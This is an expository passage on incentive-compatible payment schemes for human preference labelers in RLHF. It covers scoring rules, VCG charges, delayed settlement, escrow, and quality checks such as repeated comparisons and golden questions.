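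The 2026 paper also compares the scheme with Hedge, a standard method that multiplies each weight by $e^{-\eta \ell}$, where η is a learning rate. The two formulas are nearly identical for small losses, but Hao and Duan show that Hedge isn't truthful. Under Hedge, each additional unit of loss reduces a labeler's weight slightly less than the one before, so labelers gain by taking risks. A labeler who believes 0.70 does best to report 0.71 with a learning rate of 0.12, and about 0.81 with a learning rate of 1. The exact formula therefore matters little unless each round has a large effect.

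Hao and Duan now allow the weight to be a payment, but if labelers were paid in proportion to their weights, a truthful labeler could end up earning very little. If a weight of 1 earned $10 per round, the truthful labeler in the example would expect to earn about 80 cents in the last round. The platform could avoid this by dividing a fixed sum according to each labeler's share of the total weight. But that share also depends on everyone else's weights, and the proof covers only labelers who care about their own expected total weight, or about some increasing function of it.

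New labelers create a related problem. Hao and Duan prove that a more accurate newcomer will overtake an established labeler after at most about

$$\frac{\ln(w_k / w_i)}{\alpha \Delta}$$

rounds, where $w_k/w_i$ is the established labeler's initial advantage in weight and Δ is the difference between their average losses. They describe this as quick. With a threefold advantage, a difference of 0.09, and the same step size as before, it comes to just over 100 rounds, longer than the whole project. The result also assumes that newcomers start with less weight than established labelers. If they started at 1, as the original labelers did, anyone with a poor record could recover their influence by opening a new account.

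In another version, the platform asks only one labeler per round. It picks labelers with probabilities proportional to their weights and updates only the chosen labeler's weight. Hao and Duan prove that this version is still truthful and that regret still grows with $\sqrt{T}$, though learning is slower. In simulations with five labelers, the platform gave the best one over 90 percent of the total weight after 500 rounds when all five reported each round, and nearly 80 percent after 2,500 rounds when only one did. This was an easy test, because the best labeler's reports were within 0.1 of the outcome and the next best labeler's were off by about half.

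Hao and Duan also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to tell whether radio channels were busy, and report large gains over the alternatives. The "labelers" were probability estimates based on radio measurements from an existing dataset, not people deciding whether to report truthfully, so the experiment tests how well the platform combines reports of uneven quality.

### A share of the policy's performance

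The simplest way to use measured results is to promise every labeler a payment equal to a fixed fraction of the trained policy's measured performance, such as its win rate or users' average satisfaction. Labelers can keep answering ordinary comparisons without stating any probabilities. A labeler with no other interest in the model then wants whatever the developer measures to be as high as possible.

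But this makes truthful labels the best choice only if the training rule maximizes the same measure. Suppose users' satisfaction is 1 for a warm answer and 0 for a blunt one, and a labeler receives $1,000 times the average satisfaction. As in the earlier example with λ at 0.5, an honest labeler marks the warm answer as better 73 percent of the time, the policy gives the warm answer 88 percent of the time, and the labeler gets $881. If the labeler instead marks the warm answer as better 88 percent of the time, the score gap rises from 1 to 2, the policy gives the warm answer 98 percent of the time, and the payment rises to $982. The training rule balances the scores against the KL penalty, but the payment depends only on satisfaction, so the labeler gains by exaggerating enough to offset the penalty.

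The developer could subtract the penalty from the measured satisfaction before paying. Honest labels would then earn more than exaggerated ones, $717 against $680, because the training rule would maximize exactly what the labeler is paid for. The same reasoning makes a VCG payment truthful. Labelers might find this scheme harder to accept, though, because their pay would fall whenever the policy moved away from a starting model they had never seen.

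The exaggeration makes users more satisfied in this example because the labeler knows exactly what they like and there are only two possible answers. But labelers who offset the penalty also remove its protection against unreliable scores for unfamiliar outputs. Their labels also become specific to one training run. If the developer later retrains with a different λ, the labels will still correct for the old penalty.

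Even a share of the right measure makes truth a labeler's best choice only if the other labelers are truthful too. In the earlier example, where half the labels are coin flips and the rest are honest, the policy is warm only 72 percent of the time. If the careful labelers mark the warm answer every time, 75 percent of all labels favor it and the policy is warm 90 percent of the time, close to the 88 percent that honest labels from everyone would produce. After the penalty, each careful labeler would earn $716 instead of $670. A performance share therefore gives labelers a reason to compensate for any errors they expect from their colleagues, and the developer can't distinguish this from ordinary exaggeration. The share also does little to encourage care when there are many labelers, because each has only a small effect on the result.

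### When the labels decide which outputs users see

Measured results are also harder to use if the developer learns only from ordinary use of the model. Hao and Duan's 2024 scheme requires knowing which of two outputs customers prefer, but the new policy may rarely produce one of them. The labels also partly determine which outputs users see, so a labeler can gain by influencing that choice. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains that a standard proper scoring rule does not produce truthful reports when only the result of the chosen action can be observed. A developer can avoid both problems by showing test users the two outputs side by side.

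Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* analyzes an expert who recommends an action and predicts its outcome. In labeling, suppose the warm answer satisfies 70 percent of users and an off-topic answer satisfies none. The developer asks a labeler to recommend one answer and state the probability that it will satisfy a user, then deploys that answer and applies the quadratic score to the prediction. An honest prediction for the warm answer has an expected loss of 0.21. An honest prediction for the off-topic answer has a loss of zero, so the labeler does best by recommending the off-topic answer.

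Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this conflict limits what any payment rule can achieve. A rule that always gives the expert good reason to recommend the best action can also strictly reward honesty about that action's average value, but not about any other feature of its results. For example, a rule that rewarded accuracy about the spread of users' reactions would again favor answers with predictable reactions. They also show that every suitable rule amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the results.

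Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, give a formula that works this way. If the expert predicts an average result of $U$ for the recommended action and the actual result is $u$, the payment is

$$2Uu - U^2$$

The expert in effect buys $2U$ shares for $U^2$. A labeler who recommends the warm answer and reports 0.7 expects to earn 2 × 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.49, or 0.49. Reporting 0.9 for the same answer would buy more shares at too high a price and earn 0.45. Recommending an answer that satisfies 60 percent of users would earn at most 0.36. The labeler therefore wants to recommend the best answer and predict its success accurately.

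Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that when there are several experts, none of them may hold a negative number of shares, because an expert who profits from failure has a reason to cause it. The developer therefore cannot reward labelers who disagree with the majority by letting them bet that the policy will perform badly. It also cannot pay experts as prediction markets do, in proportion to how much their reports change its mind. An expert whose information is useless may still be owed a positive payment on average.

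Chen and Kash also consider decision makers who choose at random, with probabilities that depend on the report. A fine-tuned language model is similar, since it may give different answers to the same prompt. Such a decision maker can elicit honest predictions about every action by dividing each score by the probability of the action taken. If the policy gives the warm answer 88 percent of the time and the blunt one 12 percent, the developer multiplies the score by about 1.1 when a user sees the warm answer and by about 8.4 when a user sees the blunt one. The probabilities cancel out in the labeler's expected payment, so the labeler no longer gains by making an easily predicted answer more common.

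Scoring labelers' predictions by measured results is more practical for a deployed model, which answers many users, than for a company choosing a single marketing campaign. The developer can also calculate the probability of any given output. But a language model can phrase a long answer in countless ways, most of them extremely unlikely. If an answer had a one-in-a-million probability, the developer would have to multiply the score by a million whenever that answer appeared. Payments would be almost impossible to budget for, and a labeler might never be paid for most predictions.

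### Labelers who also care about the model

Chen and Kash assume that experts care about the decision only because it affects their pay. Hao and Duan describe labelers who want to pull the model toward their own preferences, but their proof covers labelers who only want weight. A labeler who wants a blunt model may accept less weight to get one. Suppose one of five equally weighted labelers believes that users will prefer the warm answer with probability 0.7, but reports 0. The weighted average falls by 0.14, and the labeler's expected weight in the next round is only about 6 percent lower than if they had told the truth. In the last round, lying carries no penalty because no later weight counts.

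Boutilier studies this problem with the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in a park, or rent a banquet hall if rain is too likely. She asks a weather forecaster who is related to the hall's owner. Suppose she rents the hall if the forecast is at least 0.5, the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.4, and the rental is worth 0.2 to the forecaster. With a quadratic score, reporting 0.5 instead of 0.4 adds only 0.01 to the expected loss, so the forecaster lies.

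Boutilier proposes a compensation rule, which pays the expert according to a proper scoring rule and subtracts the value the expert gets from the decision. If the mayor deducts 0.2 whenever she rents the hall, the forecaster no longer cares where the ceremony takes place and can only lose by misreporting. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes truthful reporting the best strategy has this form. The expert doesn't need to know in advance how the mayor will decide, as long as she promises to make the right deduction and the expert can later verify her decision. A developer could likewise announce the rule before training and calculate the deduction once the policy exists.

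The expert must also be willing to take part. A forecaster who expects the mayor to rent the hall anyway might prefer to say nothing and collect the benefit without a deduction. To prevent this, Boutilier requires that an honest expert always end up at least as well off as if the mayor had made the expert's favorite decision. The compensation can be as large as the expert's gain from the best decision over the worst. Paying it could become expensive if labelers have strong and conflicting views about the model.

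A more serious difficulty for RLHF is that the developer must know how much each labeler values the policy. When the labels concern taste, this is what the developer is trying to learn from them. A VCG payment avoids the problem because it is calculated from the other parties' reported values. For factual questions, the developer could perhaps estimate a labeler's stake from other information, such as who employs them, but would have to tolerate some error.

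Boutilier shows that if the decision maker knows each of the expert's values to within δ and consistently uses, for example, the lower estimate, the expert can gain at most δ by lying. With a quadratic score, even a small δ allows a noticeable lie. If the mayor deducts 0.19 instead of 0.20, the forecaster still has 0.01 to gain, which is enough to offset the score lost by reporting up to 0.1 away from the truth. The mayor loses little, because such a lie can only change her decision when the forecast is close to 0.5 and she is nearly indifferent between the park and the hall.

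A policy has no such threshold, since it can shift slightly with every label. Suppose moving a report from 0 to 1 would change the policy by an amount worth $k$ to the labeler, smaller moves have proportionally smaller effects, and the developer multiplies the quadratic loss by $s$. The labeler's best report is then

$$q = P + \frac{k}{2s}$$

if it lies between 0 and 1. With $k$ at 20 cents and $s$ at one dollar, the labeler reports 0.8 when they believe 0.7. If $s$ is ten dollars, they report 0.71. The developer can therefore reduce the distortion without knowing the labeler's stake by making the scored payments much larger than that stake could plausibly be. Boutilier also suggests choosing experts whose interests are small or agree with the decision maker's. Hired contractors who will never use the model come closer to this description than the hospitals and company departments that Sun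 and colleagues have in mind.

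## Why the payment cannot be settled when the labels are given

Before labeling starts, a developer can announce the formula for a charge or a bonus but not the amount. Suppose five groups share a model, a training run takes four days, and the developer has hardware for one run at a time. A round of labeling might then go as follows.

| Date | What happens | What the developer can now calculate |
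|---|---|---|
| 1 June | The developer announces the training rule and the payment rule, and labeling starts | Nothing |
| 5 June | The last group reports | Park and colleagues' charge, which needs only the pooled opinion |
| 9 June | Training on all the reports ends | What the policy is worth to each group, going by the reports |
| 12 June | Judges finish comparing the policy with an older model | A share of the win rate |
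| 15 June | The developer deploys the policy | Nothing new |
| 29 June | The last of five further runs ends, each leaving out one group | Sun and colleagues' VCG charge |
| 15 July | A month of users' reactions is in | A share of users' satisfaction, and the weights in Hao and Duan's 2024 scheme |

Under every scheme in the table, each party's payment depends partly on what the others report. Even a group that reports on the first day cannot get its bill before the wait for the other reports ends on 5 June.

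The wait for training runs ends on 29 June and is a delay of computation. Everything that determines the VCG charge exists on 5 June, namely the reports, the initial model and the penalty strength λ. The developer only has to work out what follows from them. With the KL penalty, there is even a formula for the total that the ideal policy would reach:

$$\lambda \ln \sum_x \pi_0(x)\, e^{s(x)/\lambda}$$

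Here $\pi_0(x)$ is the initial model's probability of output *x*, and $s(x)$ is the size-weighted sum of the groups' scores for it. In the earlier example with outputs A and B, entering group 2's scores alone gives 0.620 without any training. A language model has far too many possible outputs to add up this way. A random sample wouldn't help much, because a few rare outputs with high scores can make up most of the sum and still be missing from the sample.

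The payment depends on how users react to the policy, and on 5 June they have not yet seen it. Faster hardware can't shorten the wait because the information doesn't exist yet. The developer could train another model to predict users' reactions and would then have to wait only for the computation, but it would be paying labelers for agreeing with a prediction.

Hao and Duan assume that outcomes arrive by the end of each weekly cycle, in time for the next update to labelers' weights. If users' reactions took as long to arrive as those in the table, more than five further rounds would pass before a labeler's report affected their weight.

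### Why another formula wouldn't help

Under Sun and colleagues' training rule, payment equivalence means that no charge fixed as soon as a group reports can make truth every group's best choice whatever the others report. In the earlier example, group 1 had to pay 0.092 more for exaggerating than for telling the truth. If group 2's scores were reversed, to 1 for A and 0 for B, the difference would be only 0.046. A charge that did not depend on group 2's report would have to use the same difference in both cases, so some group would have a reason to lie in at least one of them.

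A developer that accepts equilibrium truthfulness can charge an average over the other groups' possible preferences. If group 2 is equally likely to have either set of scores, group 1 could pay 0.069 more for the exaggerated report. Telling the truth would then give group 1 the best result on average, provided group 2 is truthful and both the developer and group 1 are right about the odds. The developer could have the bill ready on 1 June without waiting for reports, but it would need far more computation, because it would have to work out the trained policy for every set of preferences that the other groups might have.

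### Fewer training runs and what they cost

*Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation* (2010) notes that VCG payments seem to multiply the computation by one more than the number of parties. Five groups would therefore need six training runs. If the developer charged 500 labelers individually, the extra runs would take 2,000 days on the same hardware, or about five and a half years.

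Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts for finding the policy that would have been trained without a given group. The one that takes less computation uses the intermediate models that developers usually save during the main run. The provider picks the saved model that is best for the other groups as a substitute for the missing policy. This needs no extra training, and the charge is never negative because the final model is one of the candidates. But a group's report influences which models the run produces, so reporting truthfully is no longer guaranteed to be the group's best strategy.

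Sun and colleagues expect the complexity of this influence to make manipulation difficult in practice, but in the example with two outputs, group 1 can manipulate the result simply by exaggerating. Suppose training moves A's probability steadily from 0.5 to its final value, which is 0.378 if group 1 is truthful. The final model is then the best for group 2 of all those saved during training, so group 1 pays nothing. If group 1 reports a score of 0 for B, the policy stays at 0.5 throughout, and group 1 again pays nothing. Group 1 therefore gets 0.750 by lying and 0.689 by telling the truth, the same as if there were no charge. The shortcut fails here because training on both groups' reports never reaches the policy that would suit group 2 alone. A run with many possible outputs takes a less direct path and might preserve some of the charge, but Sun and colleagues don't show how much.

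The other shortcut trains a separate model for each group, leaving out that group's report, but stops each run early. Since group *i*'s report has no effect on the model trained without it, truth remains the best strategy, but the provider may have to pay its clients. Suppose it stops the run on group 2's report alone when A's probability has fallen only to 0.45. That model is worse for group 2 than the final model trained on both truthful reports, so the formula gives group 1 a charge of −0.047, meaning the provider pays group 1. If group 1 lies, it owes 0.045. The difference is still 0.092, as payment equivalence requires, and group 1 is still better off by 0.031 when it tells the truth. The provider also has to do several shorter runs, and it must choose each stopping point without regard to the report of the group it is charging.

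The merged models in Sun and colleagues' experiments also avoid extra runs, because leaving out a group only requires searching the same set of models again. But if a provider had to train those models on the reward functions its clients submitted, instead of on existing reward models, each report would again influence the alternatives.

Randomization can reduce the number of runs to one. *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation* proves this for cases where each party reports a single number, and *Multi-parameter Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation* (2013) restates the result and notes that the expected welfare loss can be arbitrarily small. A reward function contains many numbers, but *Single-Call Mechanisms* (2010) also covers the VCG setting and finds that such mechanisms trade expectation against risk.

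In a simple example of the risk, the provider leaves group 1 out of training with a probability of 10 percent. If the provider includes group 1, it pays the group the total for everyone else, which is 0.592 when both groups are truthful. If it leaves group 1 out, it charges the group nine times the total that group 2 reaches alone, or 5.58. Truthful reporting is best for group 1 in both cases, because its report has no effect when it is left out, and the payment makes it want the same policy as the provider when it is included. On average, group 1 owes 0.025, which is 90 percent of the ordinary charge. But 10 percent of the time, its bill is several times more than the model could ever be worth to it. Lowering the chance of exclusion to 1 percent would produce a better model on average but raise the bill to 61.

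### When a policy's value depends on what others know

So far, we have assumed that each group knows what a policy is worth to it. In *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, Mezzetti (2004) considers parties whose values also depend on information that others hold. He shows that waiting to set payments until outcomes are known can make an efficient decision possible when earlier payments cannot.

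Suppose two hospitals will share a model, and the provider must choose between policy A, which recommends a shorter treatment, and policy B, which recommends the usual one. Only hospital 1 has data on whether the shorter treatment works for hospital 2's patients. If it works, A is worth 0.6 to hospital 1 and 0.9 to hospital 2. If it fails, A is worth nothing to hospital 2 but 0.7 to hospital 1, which would gain some of hospital 2's patients. B is worth 0.4 to each hospital either way. The provider wants the higher total, so it should choose A only if the treatment works.

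No payment fixed at the time of the report can make hospital 1 honest. Hospital 1 gains 0.2 more from A than from B if the treatment works, and 0.3 more if it fails. The provider must therefore charge at least 0.3 more for reporting success than for reporting failure to prevent false reports of success, but it can charge at most 0.2 more if it wants to get honest ones.

If the provider waits for the outcome, it can pay hospital 1 the value hospital 2 actually gets from the chosen policy. When the treatment fails, an honest report leads to B and gives hospital 1 a total of 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, while a false report leads to A and gives it 0.7 + 0 = 0.7. When the treatment works, an honest report gives it 1.5 and a false one 0.8. Hospital 1 now wants the same policy as the provider, because its payment is the value hospital 2 actually gets rather than the value hospital 1 claimed it would get.

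Mezzetti proves that this works more generally if the provider decides first, the parties then observe what the decision is worth to them, and final payments come last. Earlier impossibility results had implicitly assumed that parties could not observe their payoffs before paying. *Dynamic Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Nath, Zoeter and colleagues, 2015) summarizes two of these results. Jehiel and Moldovanu showed in 2001 that an efficient rule cannot in general make truthful reporting an equilibrium if decision and payment happen at the same time. In 2006, they and others found that when each party's information has several dimensions, the only deterministic rules that generally make truthful reporting best for each party, given that the others are truthful, are constant rules, which in training would produce the same policy whatever the labelers said.

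When labels express only taste, Mezzetti's result gives no reason to delay payment, because a VCG charge can use the reported values. The result matters when groups know different facts about what would make the model useful. Even with later payments, we cannot expect truthful labeling to be a dominant strategy for these groups. *Interdependent Values without Single-Crossing* (2018) explains that one party's false report could cause the seller to overcharge another. If hospital 1 falsely reports success, the provider might charge hospital 2 as much as 0.9 for a policy that is worth nothing to it.

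*An Assignment Problem with Interdependent Valuations and Externalities* (2023) proposes a way to settle payments earlier. The parties first report what they know, and rewards make honest reporting worthwhile. The mechanism then publishes the probabilities implied by the reports and applies an ordinary VCG payment before the true state is known. The difficulty is now in setting the rewards. In the hospital example, the provider would need other early evidence about the treatment to tell an honest report from a false one, but only hospital 1 has data.

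### Two weaknesses of Mezzetti's solution

The provider has to rely on hospital 2 to report its own payoff from the policy. In Mezzetti's mechanism, a party's payment doesn't depend on the payoff it reports, so it has no reason to lie about the payoff but also no reason to measure it. If hospital 2 doesn't measure its payoff and always reports 0.5, hospital 1 gets 0.9 for honestly reporting that the treatment failed and 1.2 for lying. Hospital 2 might also agree to overstate its payoff in return for part of hospital 1's reward.

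Nath and colleagues construct a version for repeated decisions in which parties strictly prefer to report their payoffs truthfully. In this version, the planner must choose a subset of parties to take part, those left out must get nothing, and each participant's value must depend only on the participants' information. These conditions fit their example of hospitals that outsource scans to experts, but not a shared model, which affects every group that uses it. An earlier version by Nath and Zoeter for one-off decisions doesn't need these restrictions, although the planner still has to control what the parties learn about one another's reports.

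People may also refuse to take part. Kunimoto and Zhang (2020), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values*, study a seller and a buyer who each know something about an object's value. Each trader's value is their own signal, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, plus a fraction of the other's signal. Under Mezzetti's mechanism, they trade exactly when they should, and one trader receives what the other pays. But whenever both fractions are below one, at least one trader would do better by staying away at some signal. One difficulty is that the seller may have to pay the buyer even when they don't trade.

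Kunimoto and Zhang design another two-stage mechanism in which traders pay nothing if no trade takes place. Both traders are willing to take part as long as the buyer's value doesn't depend too much more on the seller's information than the seller's value depends on the buyer's information. For example, the mechanism works when the seller's fraction is 1/3 and the buyer's is 1/2, but not when they are 1/2 and 4/5, respectively. Late payment therefore doesn't always stop people from taking part. Unlike these traders, a model provider can also add its own money if the payments don't balance.

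Under their mechanism, the seller pays a fine if the buyer's reported payoff after a trade contradicts what the two traders said earlier. Labelers might find this hard to accept, since the seller can lose money because of a careless report from a buyer whose own payment doesn't depend on it. Kunimoto and Zhang also point out that some payoffs are hard to observe. Someone who buys an artwork whose value depends on other people's admiration may not learn its quality by owning it. Similarly, a hospital may use a model for months without learning whether different advice would have served its patients better.

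### Who measures the outcome and who holds the money

Like Boutilier's forecaster, a labeler can answer truthfully without knowing how much they will be paid, as long as they trust the developer to apply the announced formula. The proofs therefore still hold when payment is delayed, but they depend on a promise that the developer may have good reasons to break.

With a performance share, the developer measures the result that determines what it owes. Under the contract that paid $1,000 times average satisfaction, each labeler received $881. If the developer reports satisfaction of 0.80, it saves $81 per labeler, or about $40,000 for 500 labelers. It can lower the figure without inventing one, by choosing harder test prompts or stricter judges. One safeguard would be to base the payment on the figure the developer publishes for its customers, so that it could save on wages only by advertising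 a weaker model.

VCG charges are harder to check. A provider that keeps the charges earns more by overstating the harm a group causes. To verify its bill, the group would need the other groups' reports, which may be confidential, and enough hardware to repeat the training. It would also have to check a policy trained without its own report. The provider never deploys that policy, so no user can say how well it would have worked.

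With penalties, the developer has the opposite problem of collecting from people who may have left. It can withhold part of their wages or ask for a deposit. Suppose the penalty is $10 times the quadratic loss, which in the earlier example kept a labeler with a stake in the model close to the truth. To pay an average of $1 per comparison to a labeler who believes and reports a 0.7 probability that users prefer the warm answer, the developer must offer $3.10 before deducting the penalty. The labeler then earns $2.20 when users prefer the warm answer and owes $1.80 when they prefer the blunt one.

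Settling many comparisons together reduces the need for a deposit. Over 100 such comparisons, the honest labeler earns $100 on average, with a standard deviation of about $18 if the outcomes are independent, so they will almost never end up in debt. A labeler who always reports 0 would owe $390. If the developer can only withhold pay, that labeler loses only the $100 they would have earned by reporting honestly, which won't deter someone with more than $100 at stake in the model. Combining comparisons doesn't help when the labeler is paid a share of overall performance, because a single measurement determines the whole payment.

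The developer also has to compensate labelers for waiting. A labeler who pays 3 percent interest a month on debt would need about $104 on 15 July to make up for not getting $100 on 5 June.

Risk is a more serious problem because it can change labelers' answers. A proper scoring rule makes truthful reporting best for people who care only about their average payment. Suppose a labeler values every doubling of a payment equally and gets ten dollars minus ten times the loss for a single comparison. If this labeler believes the probability is 0.70, their best report is about 0.62, because a report closer to 0.5 raises the lower of the two possible payments. Hao and Duan say their proof is inherently difficult to extend to people who care about how their weight varies, since each report also affects all later weights.

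### Escrow, outside measurement and repeated hiring

Escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the outcome is known, would prevent the developer from refusing to pay and the labeler from leaving without paying a penalty. For the performance share, the developer would have to deposit the maximum of $1,000 per labeler, although it expects to pay only $881. But escrow doesn't establish what the outcome was. If the developer gets back whatever the labelers don't earn, it still saves $81 per labeler by reporting 0.80. The contract could remove this incentive by sending the remainder to someone else, such as a charity, at an expected cost to the developer of $119 per labeler.

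Having an outsider measure the outcome addresses the conflict of interest more directly. In Hao and Duan's navigation example, the road sensors are operated by California's transport department, which owes the labelers nothing and gains nothing by misstating congestion. In their radio example, a platform can check whether a channel was busy by consulting an official database after the transmission, but it can also decode acknowledgment signals itself, in which case labelers have to trust it. No sensor can measure whether advice is good, so for questions of tone or tact a developer could hire an independent evaluator and agree on the test in advance, but the developer would still choose and pay the evaluator.

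The prospect of further work can replace a contract if both sides expect to continue. Kunimoto and Zhang compare two-stage mechanisms to tenure-track jobs, in which a university improves a researcher's contract after observing their work. Hao and Duan rely on repetition because they reward labelers with influence in later rounds. They object in their 2024 paper that monetary schemes involve complicated billing, and add in their 2026 paper that settling a payment with a mobile user for every query would be costly. Adjusting a labeler's weight avoids both problems because the developer only has to update a number.

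But their scheme requires labelers to return. With five labelers and the step size set for 100 rounds, someone who believes 0.7 but reports 1 throughout a round lowers their expected weight in each later round by about 1 percent. If they expect to stay for four more weeks, they lose only about 4 percent of one week's influence in total. Repetition also deters the developer from cheating only if labelers can detect it, and labelers who can't see the test results may blame an underpayment on a disappointing model.

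### Electricity markets as a contrast

Electricity markets show how later settlement can work under better conditions. In *Truthful Production Uncertainty in Electricity Markets*, Singhal, Mitridati and Romao (2026) propose that wind and solar producers report a probability distribution for their output a day ahead, then report their actual production in real time. The operator needs the forecasts because it must arrange reserve power in advance. A producer with very uncertain output is less likely to be chosen, so it has a reason to understate its uncertainty.

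The operator applies an extended VCG payment at each stage. The first payment reflects how a producer's forecast changes the cost of advance arrangements, and the second reflects its effect on costs once production is known. *Incentive Compatibility in Two-Stage Repeated Stochastic Games* (2022) also divides each day's payment between two stages, and calculates the first part from the opening bids alone. A model developer could pay an advance on 5 June, but labelers would have to wait for the part that gave them a reason to report truthfully.

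In a simulation with five producers and a demand of 100 megawatt-hours, Singhal and colleagues' mechanism rejected the most uncertain producer and bought 19 megawatt-hours of reliable power instead. The average cost was €416. When the operator knew only the producers' expected output and had to guess their uncertainty, the cost was €471 or €1,162, depending on the guess.

Labeling lacks several features of this market. Meters can record the power each producer delivers, but nobody can separately observe each labeler's contribution to a policy. The outcome is known after a day, when producers have had little chance to disappear. Recalculating the market without one producer takes about a second on an ordinary computer, while a training run in the timeline takes four days. The second report is also more useful than in Mezzetti's mechanism, because the operator still has to decide how much reserve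 power to activate. A producer that misstates its output at that point can cause a worse decision and lower its own payment.

Even under these conditions, Singhal and colleagues don't achieve dominant-strategy truthfulness for the mechanism as a whole. Honest forecasts are best for each producer only if the others are honest too, and producers may still profit by coordinating their forecasts. Taking part is also guaranteed to be worthwhile only on average, so an honest producer can lose money on a given day.

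## The case for paying at once on checks and on other labelers' answers

Supporters of immediate payment argue that the best evidence about labelers is often available on the day they work, so waiting adds little information. A developer can check a labeler's answers or compare them with other people's. For example, if it shows a labeler 60 comparisons twice, it may be able to tell the same afternoon whether that person read the outputs or guessed. A developer that pays based on the finished model's performance waits weeks for a figure that depends only slightly on any one labeler.

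### How much a check reveals about care

Liu and colleagues use a principal-agent model, which economists apply to employers who can't observe how hard someone works. Careless answers are again coin flips, and the labeler chooses η, the share of comparisons to treat carefully. The company sees only whether each checked comparison passes or fails. The probability of a pass is

$$\frac{1 + c\,\eta}{2}$$

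where $c$, a number between 0 and 1, measures how informative the check is. A labeler who always flips coins passes half the checks whatever $c$ is. A fully careful one passes all of them if $c$ is 1, but barely more than half if $c$ is close to 0.

In expert review, a labeler passes a check by giving the same label as an expert. This works poorly when reasonable people disagree. Suppose the expert always marks the warm answer about the presentation as better, while careful labelers do so 73 percent of the time. Then $c$ is 0.46, and a fully careful labeler passes 73 percent of such checks, while one who is careful with only four comparisons in five still passes 68 percent.

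Liu and colleagues calculated how many checks an ideal expert, who knew exactly what share of people preferred each output, would need to judge a labeler reasonably reliably. For three of four preference datasets, the expert needed 100 to 500 checks per labeler. If labelers each complete 1,000 comparisons a week, a company that could pay for that much expert time could have the experts do the labeling instead, but it would then need a way to check the experts.

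Their alternative is self-consistency monitoring, in which the company repeats some comparisons and checks whether the labeler's two answers match. If careful labelers change their answer 1 percent of the time, $c$ is 0.98. Suppose the company repeats 60 comparisons and allows up to two mismatches. A fully careful labeler passes this test 98 percent of the time, while one who is careful with four comparisons in five passes 4 percent of the time. Expert review would need about 1,400 comparisons like the one about the presentation to tell these two labelers apart as reliably.

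This advantage depends on why careful labelers split 73 to 27. Liu and colleagues attribute the split to differences between people whose own opinions are fairly stable. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' model, each labeler may answer the same question differently each time. If an honest labeler independently picks the warm answer 73 percent of the time, their two answers match only 61 percent of the time, and the company would need nearly 8,000 repeats.

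Repeats fail to catch the labeler who always reports preferring the blunter answer, and they also fail to catch one who always picks the longer output without reading either. The model leaves out the second labeler because it represents every careless answer as a coin flip.

### From checks to pay

If labelers cared only about their average pay, a single repeated comparison would be enough to motivate them. Suppose being careful with a share η of the comparisons takes effort that a labeler values at $20 × η², and the labeler could earn $100 elsewhere without that effort. A company that wants an η of 0.9 can offer $47 plus $73.50 multiplied by the share of repeats that match. A labeler who flips coins gets $84 on average. One who is careful with 90 percent of the comparisons gets about $100 on average after subtracting the effort, which is the most they can get at any level of care.

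With only one repeat, however, the labeler receives either $47 or $120.50. Liu and colleagues assume that labelers dislike such gambles and demand extra pay for accepting them. With 60 repeats, the standard deviation of the payment falls from $17 to about $2, so the company has to add much less extra pay. Liu and colleagues measure how far the company's result falls short of what it could achieve if it observed care directly. With pay proportional to the share of passes, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of checks. They prove that no other form of contract makes it shrink at a faster rate.

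Companies often prefer a simpler contract with a base payment and a fixed bonus for reaching a pass mark. Labelers then have no reason to do more than the bonus requires. Suppose the company requires 90 percent of repeats to match. With thousands of repeats, a labeler who is careful with slightly more than 82 percent of the comparisons is almost certain to get the bonus. If the company wants more care, it must raise the pass mark to just below the match rate it expects from a labeler who takes that much care. Some of those labelers will then miss the bonus through bad luck.

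Because labelers adjust their care to the pass mark, their chance of missing the bonus falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ as the number of checks $n$ grows, and so does the company's shortfall. If their care were fixed, the chance would fall exponentially. Going from 100 to 400 checks reduces the shortfall to about 44 percent of its previous size with a bonus and to 25 percent with proportional pay. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) extends the result for bonuses to checks with more than two possible outcomes, such as quality scores for written answers.

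### Golden questions

The same paper recommends golden questions, which are comparisons with a known answer that the company mixes in with the ordinary ones. They work like expert review restricted to cases where almost nobody disagrees. If 99 percent of careful people would choose the same output, $c$ is 0.98, and a golden question is as informative as a repeat in the earlier example. Golden questions don't require labelers to have stable opinions on close comparisons. They can also catch someone who always picks the longer output, as long as the longer one is often wrong.

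The correct answer to a check question must be nearly certain, because otherwise a labeler's wrong answer is only weak evidence of carelessness. If careful people split evenly on a question, a careful labeler and a coin flipper both pass half the time, and the company pays people for happening to share the opinion of whoever wrote the answer key.

Golden questions must also look like the rest of the work, since the company uses them to estimate how carefully a labeler labels all the comparisons. A labeler who can spot the golden questions will read those and guess the others. If the company uses only a few, labelers can share what they've seen and learn to recognize them. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend a few tens to a hundred golden questions.

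To find that many comparisons, they use an existing reward model to estimate the probability that people prefer each output, then select the comparisons with probabilities closest to 0 or 1. Experts can then remove unsuitable comparisons. On most of the six preference datasets they tested, the reward model's choice matched the recorded label in more than 90 percent of the most certain tenth of comparisons.

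The two requirements can conflict. If most comparisons in a dataset are close, an obvious one may stand out, and a labeler could guess that it is a check. Selecting check questions with a reward model also bases the answer key on earlier labels, including any errors the earlier labelers shared.

### Ninety labelers on Prolific

Liu and colleagues compared golden questions with a cruder check in an experiment on Prolific, an online platform for recruiting study participants. Ninety labelers each saw nine pairs of responses to troubling requests, such as one asking how to smuggle weapons across a border, and chose the safer response in each pair. Two of the nine pairs were checks. In the instructions, the researchers promised a bonus of half the base payment to anyone who got the checks right.

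For 45 labelers, the two checks were golden questions that looked like ordinary pairs. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence telling them which response to select. The researchers then measured accuracy on the other seven pairs.

| Type of check | Accuracy of labelers who passed both checks | Accuracy of labelers who missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
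| Explicit instructions | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

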